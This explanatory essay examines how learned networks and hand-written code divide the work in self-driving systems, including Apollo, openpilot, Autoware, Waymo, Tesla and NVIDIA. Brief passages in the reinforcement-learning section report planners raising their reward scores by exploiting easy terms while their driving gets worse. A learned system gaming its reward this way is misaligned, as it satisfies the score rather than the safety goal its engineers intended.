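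One problem with copying human drivers is that the average of several safe choices can be unsafe. Suppose a box sits in the middle of a wide lane, and half the drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. The single trajectory with the smallest squared error is the average, which runs straight into the box. Many newer planners therefore output several candidate trajectories, with a probability for each.

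Small errors also build up. A car that points one degree off course at 50 km/h drifts 24 cm sideways every second, and after four seconds it is about a metre from the centre of its lane. Careful human drivers are rarely that far off, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The training data for ChauffeurNet, a 2019 research planner, included artificial deviations to address this. Another remedy is to let the network drive in simulation while a more capable planner supplies the right action for each situation the network reaches.

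### Planning by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the planner tries out behaviour, usually in simulation, and receives a score called the reward. Training adjusts the planner to maximise the expected reward, E[R(τ)], where τ is a stretch of driving and R(τ) is its reward. According to Yang and colleagues, engineers commonly apply this to a planner already trained by imitation, often with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned that way.

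People usually have to write the reward, and the penalties they choose partly determine whether a planner will risk a crash to save time. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) deducts, for a collision, 0.1 points for each unit of speed plus an amount between 0 and 3 that varies during training. It deducts 0.1 for exceeding the speed limit and has smaller penalties for harsh braking and sharp changes in acceleration. With speed in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 50 km/h is between 1.4 and 4.4 points.

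Some researchers train a second network to supply the score. *DriveReward* (2026) used one to improve a planner that had learned only from examples, raising its driving score in simulation from 40.2 to 51.4 out of 100.

Training with a reward can also raise a planner's score while making its driving worse. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares two ways of refining the same planner. The first rewarded each planned trajectory without simulating what happened after the car followed it. The resulting planner had the best score on recorded drives, mostly because its trajectories were more comfortable. But in tests where its errors affected the situations it faced next, it succeeded only 78.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the already released model. The second method moved the simulated car after each plan, so that training included the consequences of the planner's errors, and the success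 rate rose to 95.2%.

### Slow advisers and small copies

A vision-language model is a large network trained on pictures and text, so it has learned about some things that rarely appear in driving data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with enough room to pass. A system that checks only for free space would drive past it, while the vision-language model can suggest turning round or taking another route.

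These models are too slow and too imprecise to do all the driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that they generate their output piece by piece, so their response time can be long and hard to predict, and that they often misjudge exactly where objects are. Yang and colleagues cite a delay of 99 milliseconds for one driving system that uses a language model and about 2 milliseconds for a compact planner. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during the first delay and 3 cm during the second. One solution, which Waymo uses, is to run a fast network for immediate reactions alongside a language model that advises on unusual scenes. Guan and colleagues warn that a model can give a persuasive explanation that doesn't match what it makes the car do, so the advice needs checking.

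Distillation puts some of a large model's ability into a network small enough for the car. Engineers run the large model, the teacher, on many driving situations and train a smaller student to reproduce its outputs. If the teacher gives a 70% probability to slowing down and 30% to continuing, the student learns both figures, which is more than it could learn from one example of a human driver slowing down. Guan and colleagues mention a system that uses a language model as the teacher, so the language model does not have to run in the car.

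The teacher's test results do not apply to the student, however, and the student may lose the teacher's knowledge of rare cases, which was the main reason for using a language model. Training can also go wrong when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In simulation, a teacher can receive the true position of every pedestrian, including one hidden behind a van, and brake for her. The student receives only an image of the van. It may learn to brake for vans even when nobody is behind them, or it may not learn to brake for the hidden pedestrian.

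### Three designs called end-to-end

In an interview that Understanding AI quotes, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not its architecture. It means the gradient runs from the driving output back to the part that receives the sensor data. At least three designs fit that description.

Engineers can build separate networks for detection, prediction and planning, and train them jointly. When the planner produces a bad trajectory, the gradient passes back through the predictor to the detector, which becomes more accurate about the things that matter for driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls such systems "modular end-to-end" and gives UniAD, a research system from 2023, as an example. Engineers can still test each network separately, but the networks may also pass each other learned vectors, so the human-readable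 list of objects may not contain everything the planner used.

A second design is a single network with several outputs, some of which people can read. EMMA, a Waymo research model, produces a trajectory, a list of objects and a map of the road from camera images. The list helps engineers find faults, but the network produces it alongside the trajectory rather than as a step before it, so the network could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits them. In some networks, engineers use such outputs only during training and remove them before the software goes into a car.

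The third design turns pixels into driving commands with no human-readable output in between. PilotNet, a 2016 network, produced a steering command from a camera image. A later method, conditional imitation learning, adds an instruction such as "turn left", because the same view of a junction requires different steering depending on the route. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes this method as a direct mapping from image, measurements and command to an action. If such a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers have no object list they can check to see whether the network missed her or misjudged how to respond.

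According to Guan and colleagues, most recent research systems of all three kinds output a trajectory and leave the pedals and steering to a separate controller. A car that its maker describes as fully end-to-end may therefore still use the feedback loops of classical control. Other software can check a trajectory for collisions before the car follows it, whereas a steering angle means little without the speed and a model of the car. But a good controller can hide a planner's weaknesses, so anyone reporting a planner's test results needs to state which controller it had.

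### Why not write it all by hand?

No one can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. A rule might require an upright shape between one and two metres tall with two moving legs, but it would miss a child in a pushchair, a man in a long coat and a woman bending to pick up her keys. Each exception needs another rule, which may wrongly accept signposts or shop dummies. A network trained on a million labelled examples of people makes fewer mistakes, although it has no complete definition either.

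Courteous merging is hard to write as rules because the right gap depends on whether the driver behind has slowed down to let the car in, which people judge from small cues that they can't easily list. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives the example of choosing between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Tesla used to handle such choices with written rules. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, which says that Tesla's engineers wrote and updated hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ to apply those rules.

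Cost matters as well. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida interviews the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who calls end-to-end learning "seductive" because it removes programmers' mistakes and the expense of labelling objects, but also calls it dangerous for safety.

Much of the argument for learning comes from companies that sell learned systems. It is strongest for perception, where even Mobileye and Waymo depend on neural networks, though both argue against relying on a single end-to-end network. It is weaker for rules that people have already written down, such as speed limits, which engineers can program directly instead of training a system on many examples.

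### Judgement moves into the training

An imitation planner estimates P(y | x), the probability that a human would follow trajectory y after seeing x. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz object that this favours "common & incorrect" behaviour over "rare & correct" behaviour. Their examples of the incorrect behaviour are rolling through stop signs, cutting in line and driving recklessly. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of what people usually do more precise.

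Engineers then have to specify which behaviour is correct. They can discard recordings of bad driving, give good examples more weight or write a reward. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe this as hand-written "glue code" that has moved offline, from the car to the training process. They have an interest in this argument because their company, Mobileye, sells a competing design, but evidence from other teams supports it. Niendorf and Agon's team chose which turns to add, and kept tools for balancing their dataset. *PerlAD* (2026) uses a reward with terms for collisions, lane keeping, progress and distance, and driving was best with all of them together. Yang and colleagues note that engineers usually set the weights of such terms by hand, and that a planner can raise its total score by exploiting an easy term.

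A reviewer who wants to know what a company designed its car to do should therefore read the data filters and the reward as well as the code in the car. The filters and reward are easier to read than the network, but they are not a substitute for a written planner, because they show what the engineers specified and the network may have learned something else.

### The rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop" to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system. The company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), explains how it worked. The car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping if seven conditions held:

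- the driver had enabled the feature;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists;
- visibility was good enough;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

This is Tesla's description, not the code itself, but conditions this exact almost certainly came from rules written by hand. Several of the conditions also depended on what the car's perception system detected. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

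The behaviour was easy to find because it had a name, a setting and a release number, and the correction was to switch it off. An engineer with the source code could check the correction by confirming that the software never calls the feature, then running a few tests. That check does not cover other ways a car can roll through a junction, such as when its detector misses the sign or its planner puts the stop line in the wrong place. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same test software, and Fortune (2023) lists "not coming to a complete stop" among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections.

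Later that year Musk demonstrated version 12 of the software, which Tesla had trained on videos of human driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said the software had no line of code to make it stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed, drove over the painted stop marker and carried on. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of people come to a full stop, and Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

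At that rate, only 5 of every 1,000 recorded stops would be complete, so a network trained to imitate them faithfully would give a full stop a probability of 0.5%. To raise this to 50%, engineers would have to give each full stop 199 times the weight of a rolling one, and to reach 99%, about 19,700 times. They could instead discard the rolling stops, but then they would need 200,000 recordings to get 1,000 good examples, and few of those examples might be at night or in fog.

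Another option is a reward that penalises crossing the stop line before the car has stopped. Someone has to define "stopped" and choose the penalty. If the reward also gives 0.1 points for every second saved and a full stop takes three seconds longer, rolling through scores higher with any penalty below 0.3. Engineers can also apply a written rule to the network's output. Niendorf and Agon's planner had a small rule-based layer that kept the car a minimum distance from a red light if the network's plan would have stopped it too close. A similar layer for stop signs would again give engineers a rule they can read, but it would work only when the car detected the sign.

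Finding a learned rolling stop means measuring behaviour, for instance by recording the car's lowest speed before the line at thousands of junctions. The company can do this from its own logs, but outsiders mostly have to wait for incidents. In October 2025 Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* described social media clips of Teslas gliding through stop signs, which can show that a car rolled but not why. That month NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas into other traffic violations, including running red lights (*ODI Resume*, 2025). In its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA cites 62 complaints and asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including what the system perceived and planned to do. It also asks for evidence that each relevant software change reduced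 the violations.

A correction to the network needs the same kind of evidence. If the retrained car makes a full stop in all of 3,000 independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it rolls through fewer than about 1 in 1,000 stops of that kind. The result is weak evidence of how the car will respond to a sign half hidden by a branch. Retraining also changes parameters that affect the rest of the car's driving, so the engineers have to repeat all their other tests, including those for traffic lights and merging, and check that the car hasn't started stopping for signs that face another road.

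Tesla's *Article 39* argues that a network of this kind is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That may be true of regulations that specify how the software must reach a decision. But a rule that the car must stop before the line can also apply to a network, because an inspector can test it by watching where the car stops.

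## How much is learned when the code can be counted?

Anyone can download the code for comma's openpilot and for Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese technology company Baidu. In Apollo 5.0, neural networks detect road users and predict their movements, but hand-written code determines where the car goes. In openpilot, a small neural network sets the steering and, in one mode, the speed.

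The figures for Apollo come from researchers who read its code. The history of openpilot comes mostly from comma's own release posts, which describe public code.

### Apollo's 28 models

The most detailed count comes from Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*. They studied Apollo 5.0, which has 621,324 lines of code in 4,064 files. Its trained networks are separate files that the code loads by name, so the researchers searched for the file extensions used by each training tool, such as .pt for PyTorch. They removed duplicates and outdated files, then read the surrounding code to identify each remaining network's purpose and trace its inputs and outputs. Apollo's developers confirmed many of the results.

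They found 28 models, which detect traffic lights, lane lines and obstacles, or predict how road users will move. That count treats a pedestrian predictor with four stages as one model, but counting each stage separately gives 31. No car runs all of the models at once, because a configuration file selects one of four camera-based obstacle detectors, and the choice of LiDAR network depends on whether the sensor has 16, 64 or 128 laser beams.

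All 28 models are in perception or prediction and none are in planning or control, so no network chooses the trajectory. This is true of version 5.0 but may not hold for later releases.

### The code around the models

Reading a traffic light in Apollo takes two networks and at least six pieces of hand-written code:

1. A map lookup tells the car that there is a light ahead and roughly where it will appear in the image.
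2. The first network draws boxes around possible lights and scores each one.
3. A filter removes impossible boxes, such as those with a negative area.
4. Another filter removes a box if it overlaps a second one by 60% or more, since both probably show the same light.
5. The code chooses one of three recognition networks, depending on whether the light is vertical, horizontal or square.
6. That network outputs a probability for each colour.
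7. The code picks the most probable colour, or "unknown" if no probability exceeds 0.5.
8. A tracker compares the result with recent ones. It applies rules such as that a yellow light will not turn green in the next moment, and if the network could not find a colour, it can reuse one from shortly before.

Engineers can read the last rule and argue about it. If a light turns from green to yellow just as a lorry blocks the camera, the tracker could keep reporting green for a time that depends on how much history it uses. The map lookup is also a weakness, because the networks never search for a light that is missing from the map. Peng and colleagues call the map a possible single point of failure.

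Obstacles go through a similar process. The camera detector's default threshold is 0.4 and the LiDAR detector's is 0.1, and the code discards any LiDAR cluster with fewer than three points. Trackers then match new detections to known objects using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch. A Kalman filter corrects each object's estimated motion. The same two methods combine the camera and LiDAR tracks with the radar's detections.

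Hand-written code also decides which networks run. Before prediction, Apollo sorts road users into "caution", "normal" and "ignore", and it runs no prediction network for those it ignores. For the rest, it chooses among ten routines based on the type of road user and where it is, such as in a lane or at a junction. An error in this sorting could leave a cyclist without a prediction even if every network works well.

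The networks affect one another too. Apollo uses the detected lane lines to calibrate the camera, and uses that calibration to correct the positions of obstacles, so retraining the lane network can change where Apollo places an obstacle. Peng and colleagues point out that most research at the time tested networks individually, which would miss such effects. They call for testing the networks and code together.

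### Ten seconds of driving

Peng and colleagues added a logging statement to every method (a named block of code that does one job) in Apollo to see which ones ran when they replayed 9.983 seconds of recorded sensor data. In perception and prediction, 709 of 1,994 methods ran at least once, or 35.5%. In the rest of Apollo, about 230 of 6,598 did, or 3.5%. Perception and prediction contain less than a quarter of the methods but accounted for about three quarters of those that ran.

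This is limited evidence about learning. Perception and prediction include the trackers, filters and fusion code, so a method that ran there may not have involved a neural network. The researchers also used one short recording and the default configuration, so the results can't show what runs at a busy junction or in an emergency.

They also found that Baidu's automatic tests execute only 21.5% of the lines of code and 13.3% of the branches, the alternative paths at each decision in the code. Perception had better coverage than the rest, and Apollo's developers said they had put extra effort into testing it. These figures leave out road tests and tests of the networks themselves, but they show that classical code has not necessarily been checked just because it can be.

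### How openpilot's network took over

openpilot began with a similar mixture but has moved steadily towards learning.

| Version | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Network, with a correction from detected lane lines | Classical cruise control |
| 0.8.15 | Network's path, which an optimiser turns into a feasible trajectory | Classical planning with an optimiser |
| 0.9.0 | As before | Network and optimiser in Experimental mode, classical in Chill mode |
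| 0.9.6 | Network outputs the curvature directly, with the optimiser used only in training | As before |
| 0.10 (2025) | Network, with no optimiser even in training | Network alone in Experimental mode, classical in Chill mode |
| 0.11 (2026) | Network trained in a learned simulator | As before, with the new network |

George Hotz, comma's founder, describes the beginning under his online name, geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*. His team trained a network to copy human steering angles from camera images. It drove for perhaps 10 seconds before small errors built up and the car drifted to one side. They then trained a second network to find the lane lines, and combined the two:

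steering angle = network's angle − α × (left line + right line)/2

Suppose the left line is at −1.5 metres and the right line at +2.1 metres. The average is 0.3, so the centre of the lane is 30 cm to the car's right. With α at 2 degrees per metre, the formula steers 0.6 degrees further to the right. An engineer can follow this calculation, but it works only where lane lines are clear. Hotz also found lane lines hard to label because they have no clear definition, whereas a sensor measures the steering angle directly.

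Speed control was entirely classical at first. The car's radar and the vision system detected up to two vehicles ahead, and ordinary code computed how fast to drive.

comma then added model predictive control, the repeated optimisation that Autoware uses for steering. The network output where the car should be, and the optimiser worked out how to get there. At first, openpilot fitted smooth curves to the network's path before optimising. The release notes *github commaai/openpilot v0.8.2* record that comma removed this step and passed the points straight to the optimiser. By the version in *github commaai/openpilot v0.8.15*, the planner had stopped using lane lines altogether.

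Speed control moved to the network more slowly. The post *openpilot 0.9.0* announced Experimental mode, in which openpilot drives at the speed the network predicts a human would choose, including slowing for bends and stopping at traffic lights. Chill mode, the default, kept the classical method for speed.

comma removed the optimiser in stages. It first moved the steering optimiser from the car into training, where it calculated the correct answers for the network to learn. According to *Releases*, the project's list of changes, the network in version 0.9.6 output the curvature directly. In *openpilot 0.10*, comma replaced the optimiser in training too and removed it from speed control in Experimental mode. One reason was that the optimiser needed careful tuning to be neither too aggressive nor too timid.

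A world model replaced it. This is a large network that predicts what the cameras will show next, given recent images and a steering and acceleration action. The post *openpilot 0.11* describes one with 2 billion parameters, which comma trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of video from users' cars. comma then trains a much smaller driving network in the video that the world model generates.

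If the simulated car drifts a metre to the right, the world model can produce an action that leads back towards where the human went, because it also receives one second of images from later in the original recording. Training adjusts the driving network to output the same action. These corrections provide examples of recovery, which human recordings mostly lack.

Earlier versions trained in a simulator that used geometry to shift recorded images. It could simulate only small changes in speed, and the driving network learned to rely on flaws in the images. According to comma, a driving network can't do this if it is smaller than the simulator. This hypothesis about training may be right, but the driving network could still learn errors from the world model. An engineer can check the old simulator's geometry by reading its formulas. To check the learned simulator, comma has to command a known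 movement, such as a metre to the left, and measure whether the generated video shows it.

The evidence that the new network drives better is also limited. According to comma, people running the nightly test version of openpilot now use Experimental mode more than the classical cruise control. These users chose to try unfinished software, and we can learn little about rare crashes from their preference.

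### What is still classical in openpilot

Version 0.11 still has a good deal of classical engineering below the network. (comma has since published updates, including 0.11.2 in October 2026.) Suppose the network outputs a curvature of 0.01 per metre, a bend with a radius of 100 metres. At 50 km/h, the car needs v² × 0.01 = 1.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On many cars, openpilot's fitted torque model converts that acceleration into a steering command, allowing for the sideways slope of the road. Other cars accept a steering angle instead, and the manufacturer's steering unit moves the steering to that angle.

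A Kalman filter still estimates the car's motion. Erratic satellite positioning readings could, in rare cases, worsen its estimates and so affect the steering, a failure that involved no learning. After finding this problem, comma removed satellite positioning from the filter's inputs.

In Chill mode, a classical policy sets the speed behind the vehicle ahead (the lead car). But a network detects the lead car, so the policy depends on how comma trained that network. Before version 0.10, comma filtered out 78% of low-speed frames when training the lead-car output. Comma says that lowering this to 52% significantly improved detection of stopped cars, and it also tested the change in 25 simulated approaches. Someone reading only the speed policy would not find this cause of poor braking, because it was in the training-data filter.

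Detecting stopped cars matters a great deal for openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes were into stopped vehicles, but it is not yet known whether openpilot was in control.

The network has some influence over speed even in Chill mode. If it predicts that a human would not press the accelerator, for instance when approaching a red light, openpilot holds back from accelerating. What openpilot controls also depends on the car. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars, but on others only keeps the car in its lane and leaves following and braking to the factory cruise control.

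### The limits on each command

A separate microcontroller sits between openpilot's main computer and the car. It runs safety code, written in C, that checks every message openpilot sends to the car. The checks compare numbers with fixed limits, such as the maximum torque openpilot may apply.

On some Fords, the code limits the curvature according to speed. A limit of a on sideways acceleration allows a curvature of at most

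κ = a/v²

If the limit on lateral acceleration is, for example, 3 m/s², the tightest bend the code allows has a radius of about 64 metres at 50 km/h and about 257 metres at 100 km/h. If a faulty network commands a sharper turn, the code blocks it, regardless of the camera images.

Code like this is unusually easy to test. If a limit is 300 units, testing 299, 300 and 301 covers the important cases. comma checks its tests with mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the safety code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". If the tests still pass, they have a gap. The new version of this check takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes, so developers can run it after every code change.

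The limits restrict how violently openpilot can act, but they do not make the network's choices safe. A car 1.9 metres wide, starting in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, has only 0.8 metres on each side. At the limit of 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, it could cross the line in about 0.7 seconds. A real car would take longer, because the steering needs time to turn. The safety code has no information about lanes or other road users, so the driver has to notice when the car is going the wrong way.

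### Autoware's new planner

Autoware is now making the change that openpilot made, but it is keeping its old planner available. Autoware Foundation's *News* dates the release of Autoware 2.0 to 2 November 2026. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* explains that the rule-based planner remains the default, but users can select a learned one by changing one setting at launch.

The alternative is Autoware's *diffusion planner*, first released publicly in July 2025. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise in several steps until a plausible trajectory remains. It receives the tracked objects, map, route and traffic lights from the existing stack, so it still depends on Autoware's detectors and trackers. It also outputs predictions for other road users and turn-signal commands.

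Changing the setting lets a network choose the trajectory without any change to the code. A validator checks both planners' trajectories before they reach the controller. In the intended design, several planners would propose trajectories at once, and a selector would reject unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest. The selector's safety gate can reject trajectories that cross a boundary on the map or break traffic-light rules. Autoware 2.0.0 does not launch this gate in its standard setup, but a count of the code would still include it as classical safety code.

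There is little evidence yet on how such planners behave in a complete stack. Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a diffusion planner inside Autoware and noted that the usual benchmarks leave out delays in passing messages between programs. Even so, the Japanese company TIER IV planned to introduce a combination of diffusion planning and rule-based components at 50 locations across Japan, starting in early 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

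Autoware 2.0.0 includes only the first step of the project's published plan, the learned planner. Later steps move towards a single network that does all the driving, and then add separate safety perception and a "safety guardian" to check that network. On 11 November 2026 the foundation released an end-to-end model, AutoE2E, outside the main software.

### Apollo and openpilot by the five measures

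The only available line count for openpilot is about 50,000, from Fontana's (2021) thesis on version 0.8.7, which predates the current software.

| Measure | Apollo 5.0 | openpilot 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Code belonging to learned parts | At most about 23% of methods, counting all of perception and prediction | No count of the share, with about 50,000 lines in total in 2021 |
| Trained models | 28, only some of which run in any one car | 3 by comma's description: two for driving and one that watches the driver |
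| Computing time spent on networks | Not measured | Not published |
| Authority over the car's motion | No network chooses the trajectory | A network chooses the steering, and the speed in Experimental mode |
| Safety claims that rest on evidence about a network | Claims about detecting road users and predicting their movements | Claims that the car steers, and in Experimental mode brakes, correctly |

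The last row is a judgement based on the two designs, since neither count comes from a safety case. For openpilot, a claim that the driver can correct a mistake in time requires evidence about how well people supervise the car, as well as evidence about the code and networks.

Apollo has about twelve times as many lines of code as openpilot had in 2021, and about nine times as many learned models. By the number of models, Apollo is the more learned system, but learned models have far more control over the driving in openpilot. In openpilot 0.11, a small network chooses the steering from two seconds of context at five frames a second. The code around it handles cameras, messages, logging, the screen and more than 300 car models, so most of it would remain if comma replaced the network.

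The split between learned parameters and written code affects how engineers should review an update. comma can change how every car steers by shipping a new parameter file, with little change to the code. A reviewer who looked only at the changed lines might conclude that the update was minor. For Apollo 5.0, a new detector would also need testing, but engineers could give the planner the same list of objects before and after the update and expect the same trajectory.

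## How do companies divide the work in cars on the road today?

Waymo, Tesla and their main competitors do not publish the software in their cars, so outsiders can't count its learned and classical parts as Peng and colleagues did for Apollo. The evidence comes from company blog posts, release notes, conference talks and investor slides. These make it fairly clear that neural networks do nearly all the perception in the newer systems and usually choose the trajectory too. The companies disclose much less about controllers and runtime checkers, which probably contain most of the remaining classical engineering.

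### Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping

Most driver assistance in use is much simpler than the systems that make the news. Spyrosoft, a software supplier, describes traditional Level 2 assistance as software that maps detected objects to preset responses. Carmakers rarely publish this code, but the textbook version of adaptive cruise control gives a good idea of it. A radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is changing, and the software calculates an acceleration:

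a = k₁(d − d₀ − hv) + k₂(u − v)

Here d is the gap, d₀ the gap the car should leave when stationary, h the time gap the driver has selected, v the car's speed and u the speed of the vehicle ahead. At 50 km/h, with d₀ = 3 metres and h = 1.5 seconds, the car should stay about 24 metres back. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, the car brakes at about 0.9 m/s² if the gap is 20 metres and the vehicle ahead is 1 m/s slower.

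None of this needs a neural network, and an engineer can work out the response to any gap and speed in advance. Deciding what counts as a vehicle ahead is harder. Many older systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects, because road signs and bridges produce them too, so they may also ignore a stopped car. The driver has to make up for this known weakness in a written rule.

Lane keeping needs a camera, and in recent cars a neural network usually finds the lane lines in the image. The system can do the rest with arithmetic. If a front wheel is 40 cm from the line and the car is drifting towards it at 0.2 m/s, the wheel will reach the line in two seconds. A simple system might steer back once that time falls below one second.

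### Waymo

In Waymo's driverless taxis, neural networks also generate the trajectory, according to the company's December 2025 description of the design. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, and outputs a list of objects along with learned vectors that describe the scene in more detail. A vision-language model that advises on unusual scenes works alongside it. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, maps the road and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo distils the networks in the car from much larger ones.

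Waymo trains these parts end-to-end. It uses learned vectors because, as co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. It also uses readable objects, partly for testing. If engineers know what was on the road in a recording, they can check, without running the rest of the stack, whether the encoder found it all.

A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes this layer as "AI-based" and as a check against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer could combine learned components with ordinary code. If the decoder proposes stopping from 50 km/h in 10 metres, a line of ordinary code can reject the trajectory, because it requires about 9.6 m/s² of braking, more than dry asphalt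 can usually supply. But to check that a trajectory leaves enough room for a cyclist, the layer needs a prediction of where the cyclist will be in two seconds, which probably comes from a network.

Waymo says the layer incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some of the limits may therefore exist only as penalties used to train a network, which would then satisfy them only approximately. The layer may also not be fully independent of the world decoder, which outputs "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the trajectory. Waymo does not disclose what those signals contain, how often the layer rejects a trajectory or what the car does when that happens.

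In *A look under our trunk* (2026), which describes the car's computer, Waymo calls its architecture "ML-primary" (ML stands for machine learning) and describes a custom chip that runs networks on raw LiDAR, radar and camera data. The chip also reduces noise in dark images by combining several frames. Learning may therefore have replaced some of the classical signal processing at the front of the stack, though Waymo does not say how much. Waymo gives coordinating the software, moving data and logging as examples of work that involves no machine learning. The car may still have a classical controller, since these are only examples and Waymo has not described its controller.

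The computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other fails. This protects against hardware faults, but not against an unsafe trajectory that both halves would compute.

### Tesla

Tesla made its clearest statement about written code in one sentence of the release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving. It wrote that one end-to-end network had replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" in the city-streets driving stack, according to the copy on Not a Tesla App, a site that tracks Tesla's updates. Fortune (2025) reports that motorway driving still used hand-written commands until the end of September 2024.

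Others have described a larger change than the release note does. Kothari reported that Musk said during his demonstration that "basically none" of the old C++ was left. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that a single network replaced the entire stack, from camera input to the car's controls. The release note covers driving on city streets but gives no information about the code that processes images, operates the brakes or handles emergencies. We also can't convert the 300,000 lines into a percentage, because Tesla has not published the total size of its software.

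Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, has given the most detail since then. The network receives camera video, navigation, the car's motion and sound, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. At a conference in June 2026, he illustrated how much the network has to compress. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese account of the talk, bases the calculation on 30 seconds of video from seven 5-megapixel cameras at 36 frames a second. Dividing the frames into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels gives about 1.5 billion blocks. Elluswamy put the input at roughly 2 billion units and the output at two, but warned that this was not the exact configuration.

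The same account gives the network's speed as 36 cycles a second. At 50 km/h, the car moves 39 cm in each cycle. Something still has to turn each steering and acceleration value into motor current and brake pressure, and hold it steady until the next one arrives. Tesla's network probably does not drive the steering motor directly, although Tesla engineer Kurek, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes the company's models as running from "pixels-to-actuation". In openpilot, classical code still converts the network's choice of steering into commands. On the personal website *Tesla FSD Perception*, kvynlim, an outsider, plausibly infers that a thick layer of signal processing, calibration, state estimation and rules remains around Tesla's network.

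It is also unclear how much of Tesla's emergency braking is learned. Teslas have active safety features that work while a human is driving. According to a profile published with the transcript of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), Elluswamy said that the end-to-end system made it possible to brake for crossing vehicles. If so, the driving network, or something trained with it, now contributes to emergency braking. Tesla has not explained whether a separate emergency system can overrule the network while Full Self-Driving is on.

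The network also produces outputs that people can read, including occupied space, vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in ordinary language. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) called everything except the control actions "auxiliary", though useful for getting those actions right. Engineers can use the auxiliary outputs to investigate mistakes, such as by checking whether the network misjudged the shape of a space when the car parked too close to another one. Elluswamy also thinks the outputs give some guarantee of safety, but neither talk describes a runtime checker that compares them with the proposed steering before the car acts.

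He does describe a cross-check between two chips, each of which runs a copy of the networks and can drive the car if the other fails. Copies of one network that receive similar images will often make the same mistake, so this design mainly protects against broken hardware.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

In January 2026, NVIDIA said its DRIVE AV software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has an end-to-end stack for "core driving" and a parallel classical stack that adds redundancy and safety limits. The CLA's version is Level 2 driver assistance, and NVIDIA expected it to reach US roads by the end of the year. A planned Level 4 Mercedes S-Class also runs the two stacks side by side, according to eeNews Europe.

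NVIDIA uses "classical" more broadly than earlier sections do. An NVIDIA product page describes the second stack as safety-certified perception and planning. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that the modules of a traditional stack may use machine learning. This stack very likely uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, so "classical" probably refers to its separate modules and written planning rules. NVIDIA does not disclose how much of the stack it trained.

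The public accounts also differ on how the car chooses between the two:

- Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to the simpler system when confidence is low, as TechInformed reported.
- Sarah Tariq, who runs NVIDIA's driving software, said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).
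- Spyrosoft describes the classical stack as a boundary that applies all the time, not a fallback.

Taken literally, these descriptions lead to different behaviour, though they may be loose descriptions of one mechanism. Suppose the end-to-end network misses a pedestrian and plans, with high confidence, to continue at 50 km/h, while the classical stack detects her and plans to stop. A switch that depends only on the network's confidence would let the car continue. An evaluator that compares both paths would select the plan to stop, as long as it checks them against the classical stack's list of objects. A permanent boundary would block the network's path without comparing the two.

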